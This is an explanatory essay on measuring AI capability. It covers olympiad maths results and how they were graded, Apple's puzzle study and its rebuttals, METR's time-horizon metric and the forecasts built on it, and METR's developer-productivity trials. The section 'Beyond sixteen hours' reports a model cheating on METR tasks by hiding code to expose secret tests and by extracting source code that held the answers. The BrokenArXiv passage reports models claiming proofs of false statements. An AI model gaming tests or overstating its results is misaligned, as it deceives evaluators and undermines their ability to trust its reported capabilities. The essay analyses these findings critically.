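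Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, which their scores support. They also forecast that closing the gap would take "substantial advances", which a low score on six problems can't settle. At least one reader expected otherwise at the time. In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the author recalls writing in March that models like o3-mini already had much of the raw material for many of these problems and could probably solve them with minor improvements.

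### Gold medals, and who did the grading

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's Gemini Deep Think also scored 35. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google's result was officially certified.

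The companies disagreed publicly about when to announce their results. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO had asked the companies it was working with to publish on 28 July. In posts that Willison collected, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that his company had waited so that the students could receive their acclaim first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that OpenAI had spoken with an IMO board member before sharing its results.

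Official certification of the AI scores may have been less rigorous than it sounds. IMO coordinators mark contestants' work using confidential marking schemes, and consult team leaders and one another to keep the marks consistent. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate AI proofs on the spot. No formal rules governed the AI entries. Epoch AI later wrote that the grading had gone smoothly, with official judges applying the same criteria as for students. The coordinator's account is a reason to doubt the procedure, but it doesn't show that either company's score was wrong.

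Outsiders could not check these results by running the models, because OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. *MathArena* (2025), which describes the ETH Zurich group's wider testing project, reports that the best publicly available model scored slightly under 40 percent on the same IMO problems. An outside evaluator in July 2025 would therefore have found a top score less than half as high as the one two companies had already reached.

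By the following spring, released models had caught up. The ETH Zurich group tested models on the 2026 USAMO, using a jury of models to grade the solutions before reviewing every one by hand. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, a month after the contest, so published solutions could have helped it, but they can't explain the rise from below 5 percent to GPT-5.4's score. Other models scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 74.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0 percent.

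At the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July, seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also claimed full marks for their systems. Xiaohongshu said that the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and that IMO organisers graded the answers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), by the developers of NVIDIA's Nemotron, reports that official graders gave the system 30 points, one above the gold-medal cut-off.

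| Contest | System | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | best of the first six models | under 5% | ETH Zurich group's judges |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 30% | ETH Zurich group's judges |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 83% | former medallists |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 83% | IMO coordinators and experts |
| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | models, then human review |
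| IMO 2026 | Nemotron | 71% | official IMO graders |
| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 100% | IMO organisers, by the company's account |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100% | another model, then review by three past medallists |

The Claude result comes from the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), whose graders gave no credit for a proof with a gap in an essential step. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, but the weaker models failed problem 3 in all eighteen runs. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said that he had tried four leading AI systems and that all of them scored 42. "The frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math," he wrote. It is unclear who graded his proofs, which matters because model graders still make mistakes on the hardest problems. Two automatic evaluations by Nemotron's developers both gave credit for proofs of problems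 3 and 6 that the official graders gave one point each.

Models still claim to have proved things they haven't, even though their scores have improved. For a test called BrokenArXiv, the ETH Zurich group altered true statements from recent mathematics papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passes if it objects or says it can't find a proof. In the May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 38 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent. GPT-5.4 failed more often than not, even though it could write nearly perfect olympiad proofs.

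### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) criticised mathematics benchmarks for a different reason. People had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse, which suggests that the older problems had leaked into the models' training data. The Apple team chose four puzzles so that it could control the difficulty of its tests.

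In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to trade places. In river crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens.

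The team compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off. On small puzzles, the direct versions did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers".

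### Long answers and small errors

The best-known rebuttal appeared within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the puzzles had tested how much a model could write rather than how well it could reason. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution has

$$2^n - 1$$

moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the list. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. No model could have written out a full solution for 15 disks.

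The objection is right about the largest towers, but the models had started to fail at seven or eight disks. A list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, or 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen's first version explained this by assuming that a model writes out the full list again at every step of its reasoning, which would exhaust the limit at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. That version had also stated five tokens per move but used ten in its formulas. Lawsen corrected both errors and conceded that the collapse comes well before the limit, but kept the conclusion, now arguing that models choose to stop early. The evidence was a replication by the X user @scaling01, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

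Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had made wrong moves long before they reached the limit on output length. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255. This is a good answer to Lawsen's second explanation, because a model that merely cut its answer short would still get the moves it wrote right.

Another explanation fits much of the Hanoi data better, and it doesn't require a barrier. A single wrong move fails the whole attempt. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect list is p raised to the number of moves:

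| Disks | Moves | Perfect list if p = 99% | Perfect list if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

A model that makes errors on 1 percent of moves, however many disks there are, would seem to collapse between five and ten disks. A later model that made a tenth as many errors would seem to collapse at about three more disks. Lawsen's paper includes this formula but uses it to criticise other work on the limits of language models.

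The Apple team tested a related objection by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. The model still failed at eight disks. But removing the randomness doesn't remove the errors, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed threshold, since in Blocks World R1 collapsed at 4 blocks with the temperature at zero and only at 30 with normal randomness.

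A constant error rate doesn't fully explain these failures, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got through about 100 moves with 10 disks, so its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle. It also failed river crossings of only 11 moves, which a model with 99 percent accuracy per move would solve about nine times out of ten. The team suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web and that models had seen few of them in training. That may well be true, but the failures would then reflect a gap in the training data rather than a fundamental barrier.

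### River crossings with no solution

The clearest error in the Apple paper was in the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the team counted every attempt at these sizes as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which retested the Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles, confirmed that some of the starting positions were unsolvable. Lawsen also claimed that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzle was unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so.

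In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped river crossings with six or more pairs and towers of more than 12 disks. They described the river-crossing sizes as "less suitable" for testing planning, though those puzzles have no solution. They argued that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved. The models did do badly, then, but the larger puzzles had added nothing to the evidence for a collapse.

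Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team replied that the standard program is probably in the training data, so a model could produce it without understanding the puzzle. They compared their own test to a teacher asking students to integrate by hand even though software could do it.

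Both sides are partly right. The models could write the method as a program, but their failed lists show that they couldn't reliably carry it out move by move for hundreds of moves. Many people who can explain the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in writing out 1,023 moves, and few would conclude that they can't reason. The Apple team did not test people on the puzzles, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models'.

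These replications and replies date from 2025, so they don't show how current models would do on the same puzzles. The closest recent evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of the private games using its developer's harness. The games differ from the Apple puzzles, but finishing them also requires long sequences of valid moves.

### An overtaken result and an unsupported one

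The models available in March 2025 earned less than 5 percent on the USAMO. GPT-5.5 later scored 98 percent, which doesn't make the earlier scores wrong, but they no longer show what current models can do. Anyone who still cited them in a debate in 2026 was describing models a year out of date.

The Apple paper's main conclusion was weak from the start. To show that an approach faces a fundamental barrier, the team would have had to rule out ordinary causes of failure, such as small errors that add up, gaps in training data and faulty test items. It tested only a few models, and some of its puzzles were impossible. Even if every model of 2026 failed the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, the paper would not have shown why. Its narrower findings are more durable, including that models put less effort into harder puzzles and did not benefit from being given a solution method. Lawsen called the results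 "valuable engineering insights" but rejected the claim about reasoning.

The rebuttal also lost some credibility in the dispute. Lawsen said the AI model Claude Opus had done most of the writing and thought it deserved to be first author. By Lawsen's account, most commenters then insisted that any mistakes must be AI hallucinations, although a human reader of the draft had suggested the wrong assumption about repeated lists. The rebuttal was right about the unsolvable puzzles but wrong about the token limit.

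The ETH Zurich group's standing seems to have grown after newer models surpassed the scores it had reported. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists reports that use the group's tests to evaluate new models from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One of these models is Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google's Flash-Thinking model had scored 1.8 points out of 42 in the group's original test.

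## METR's time horizon: a measurement that forecasts are built on

Scores of 98 percent on an olympiad and 2 out of 68 on the Erdős conjectures are not on a common scale, so a forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from them. In March 2025 the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) proposed the time horizon, usually measured at a 50 percent success rate, as a scale that covers both weak and strong models. Forecasts soon built on it, including *AI 2027*, which called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin replies that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether such forecasts will come true.

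### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Longer ones include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours).

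METR paid professionals to do the tasks and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task of length t is

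$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 percent. The slope β measures how fast success falls off each time the task length doubles. Setting p to 80 percent and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

If a model has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, its 80 percent horizon is about 48 minutes, which is 4 hours halved (ln 4)/0.6 ≈ 2.3 times. The same curve predicts 77 percent success on one-hour tasks and 23 percent on 16-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical of the 2025 paper, where the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

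A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually works several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

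### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
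| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |

Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, after enlarging the suite to 228 tasks and retesting 14 models, METR (2026) reported that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days, about 7-fold if every 131 days and 17-fold if every 89 days.

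Part of the difference came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new suite lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks it drew the new tasks from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

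In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The table's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is corrected, but the other figures date from before the fix.

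Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted logistic curve, which can raise the 50 percent horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

### How a trend becomes a date

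To get a date, a forecaster chooses a target horizon, counts the doublings needed to reach it and multiplies by the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, so reaching the target takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. A model would reach it in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in the middle of 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days.

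The forecast dates depend less on the starting horizon than on its growth rate. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, each date would be one doubling later, or three to seven months. For the same reason, Kwa's team wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead to tasks of days or weeks within a decade. Their extrapolation gave a central date of mid-2029 for a one-month horizon, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued.

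Some forecasters also expect the doublings to get faster, because a system that could do anything a person can would have no finite horizon. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the last. All future doublings together then take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. If each takes only 5 percent less, the total is 80 months. In a note on limitations written for METR in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors warned that changing a parameter of this sort in AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it with.

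### Few long tasks, and few people who have done them

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those, so the rest rely on estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version. The original suite had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60 percent of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

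METR agrees that individual horizons are imprecise. It found that about 80 percent of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of 4 of the true length. Such errors tend to inflate the top of the scale, because overestimated tasks are more likely to be listed among the longest. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

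METR argues that the trend can be sound even if the time horizons themselves are wrong. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of about 10,000, so random errors of a factor of two or three in each length barely change the trend's slope. An outside reanalysis supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the usual variation in completion times between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

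Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. Suppose METR's estimates for one-minute tasks are right, but a suitable expert would need only 96 minutes for a task listed at eight hours. The two tasks are then 6.6 doublings apart instead of 8.9. If the error grows steadily between them, a doubling time of 89 days becomes 120. METR acknowledges in its note that a bias in the estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

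Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard for models either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which probably makes progress in those two years look faster than it was. This effect can't explain the rise from 1 hour to 12 hours over the following year.

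### Who the people were

Witkin's harshest criticism concerns METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task in the main set. It paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for the fastest time. Witkin argues that most people could not expect to win the speed bonus, so they could earn more by working slowly. The recruits also lacked context. On some of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code.

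METR gave Witkin no comment before publication, but the tracker page and the January note answer much of this criticism. The contractors were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR says their times represent a new hire or freelancer, not an expert who knows the project, and acknowledges that experts would probably be faster. But some of METR's other choices, such as leaving out failed attempts, make tasks look shorter. Including those attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

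Forecasts of when AI can replace a project's experienced engineers should therefore be later. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which adds about 16 to 28 months if the time horizon doubles every 207 days, or 7 to 12 months if it doubles every 89 days. Witkin's conclusion that "the METR graph cannot be saved" is too strong, because an error of that kind delays the date without flattening the trend.

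### Tidy tasks and real research

The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt. Kwa's team rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 paper solved more than 30 percent of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. METR answers that scores on the messier half rose at a similar rate to those on the other half, with no sign of a plateau.

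That comparison only covers tasks a program can score. According to the January note, this limit is hard to escape because companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so a tester who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities has to build more realistic ones than the companies do. METR also mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This selection could bias the results, though it is milder than the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam, which Kwa and colleagues criticised.

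OpenAI has since published data on real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of internal research tasks the company's agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures like these contradict the METR extrapolations, and that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 percent success has grown far more slowly than the forecasts imply.

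Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four figures shows why both sides can find support in them. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, a rate between METR's fastest and slowest. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points per month are too few for a precise fit, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But the horizons are clearly much shorter than on METR's suite, and OpenAI's agents seem to have completed more of the long tasks in October without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

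### Why 50 percent?

Few employers would delegate work to a system that fails half the time. Kwa's team checked whether the success threshold affected the trend and found a doubling time of 204 days at 80 percent, almost the same as at 50 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the threshold doesn't matter, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. According to the January note, the 80 percent figure is something of an afterthought, and better results on hard tasks can lower it.

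Some work needs a success rate of 98 percent or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would be zero. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the one at 50 percent, but this is an assumption.

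### From task length to jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge built up over months, and can't be scored automatically. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, Opus 4.6's 12-hour software horizon would correspond to a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for operating a computer by sight.

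Even within software, doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double the amount of work automated. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. To estimate how much a model speeds people up, a forecaster also needs to know how long they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output, and the task suite doesn't record any of these.

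### Beyond sixteen hours

By February 2026, METR (2026) considered its enlarged suite nearly saturated. No task in it is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the far end of the curve. On 8 May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that are unreliable.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three results:

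| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other models. That may be a sensible judgement about risk, but a forecaster can't use it as evidence for the trend because it is partly based on the trend.

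### What would have refuted the trend

A single result could hardly have been strong evidence against exponential growth. When METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an "on-trend" improvement in late 2025, it estimated the model's time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes, a range that covers 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 207 days. Several frontier models in a row with no gain would have been strong evidence, as would a plateau on the messier tasks.

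Neither happened while the suite could still measure the best models. o3 had a time horizon of two hours in April 2025. Doubling every 207 days from there would give about five and a half hours by February 2026, and METR measured 12 hours. METR's most cautious analysis of Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and corrects for noise, gives 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. So growth continued at least at the original pace. The seven-month doubling time was probably too long for 2024 and 2025, since 89 days lies well outside the paper's interval of 166 to 240 days.

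The June measurement was too imprecise to show whether the faster pace had lasted. Starting from Opus 4.6, a doubling time of 89 days would give a time horizon of about 36 hours by June, and a doubling time of 207 days would give about 19 hours. The measurement's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes both values, as well as no improvement since Opus 4.6.

METR has also found evidence of acceleration without using time horizons. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff with access to internal data examined how fast the company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic redacted most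 of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks followed on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

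## METR's trial of AI help for software developers

Time horizons measure what a model can do by itself, but many forecasts also assume that high coding scores mean AI will make working programmers much faster. When METR timed experienced developers on their own projects in spring 2025, the developers took longer with AI than without it. The assumption had looked likely earlier that year because OpenAI had announced a score of about 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and people in two laboratory experiments had finished small programming exercises 21 and 56 percent faster with AI.

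### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined the tasks before the flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into more pieces or writing longer code.

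The 136 tasks with AI took 19 percent longer than the 110 without it, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. The estimate comes from a regression that adjusts for difficulty:

$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is error. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. A plain comparison of averages gives a 34 percent increase in time, partly because random assignment by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

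Developers reported their own times, and the screen recordings are consistent with those reports. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25 percent when measured from the recordings' length and 24 percent when measured from the developers' reports.

### What people had expected

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
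| the developers, beforehand | −24% |
| the trial | +19% |
| the developers, afterwards | −20% |

Without the forecasts, anyone could have claimed afterwards that AI was obviously never going to help developers who knew their code so well. Becker's team had offered the experts up to $50 or $100 for accuracy and told them about the projects, the trial's design and the developers' experience with AI, so the experts can't explain their error by saying they had beginners or small projects in mind.

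The forecasts were single numbers without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Bayes factor from them. Because all three groups expected AI to save time on average, the result counted against a shared belief rather than for one side of a dispute.

The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. This belief may help explain the slowdown, because they were free to stop using AI but did not know it was slowing them down. It is also a reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate how much AI speeds them up. The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI. It did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they had forecast a smaller saving.

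### Objections to the slowdown

Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues found about the same slowdown among those who had. They also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours was about 25 percent faster with AI. A second developer later reported over 100 hours of experience, and including that person brings the group's estimated speedup to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

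The team largely accepts the objection about project size. Developers said that AI made stray changes in large codebases and didn't know the unwritten reasons behind existing code. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they already knew how to do, so the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code.

A preliminary test suggests why high benchmark scores didn't carry over to the trial. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the trial's projects, often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. Much of this code would pass a benchmark that only checks whether it works, but a project's maintainers would send it back.

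The trial had only sixteen developers, and they weren't a random sample. Three-quarters of them were slower with AI, so the result didn't come from one or two unusual people. However, the published interval for the slowdown starts at only 2 percent, and an analysis that allows for chance in who took part gives a somewhat wider interval. The trial is strong evidence against the time savings of 24 to 39 percent that people had forecast for this setting, but weaker evidence that AI slowed such developers down at all.

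The models in the trial are now long out of date. Developers mostly used the best ones then available, but did most of the work in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. Becker's team wrote that better models might soon speed up the same people on the same projects. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

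### The follow-up and its missing tasks

The same participant had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Withholding tasks in this way became a serious problem in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks and were paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

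METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits, it estimates a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable. More developers than before had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay probably also made people less willing to take part.

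Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and withholds the three that gain most from it:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 submitted | 14 | 14.7 | +5% |
| 3 withheld | 6 | 1.5 | −75% |
| all 10 | 20 | 16.2 | −19% |

The trial would show a 5 percent slowdown, even though AI cuts the developer's total working time by 19 percent. The coin flip can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit. The trial would also underestimate the savings if the developers who benefit most refuse to take part. If AI saves eight developers 4 percent of their time and would save 50 percent for two others who refuse, the trial would show a saving of 4 percent, when the average across all ten is about 13 percent.

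This bias lowers the estimated gain only if developers can tell which tasks gain most from AI, and the first trial suggests that they can. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Other problems are harder to assess. Some developers did unrelated work while an agent was running, which makes their reported times doubtful. People who have stopped coding by hand may also have become slower without AI, which would exaggerate the gain.

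An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated how large the hidden gain might be. It found a 20 percent speedup, compared with 6 percent overall in METR's data, but its author deliberately chose values that lean towards large gains. Based mainly on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

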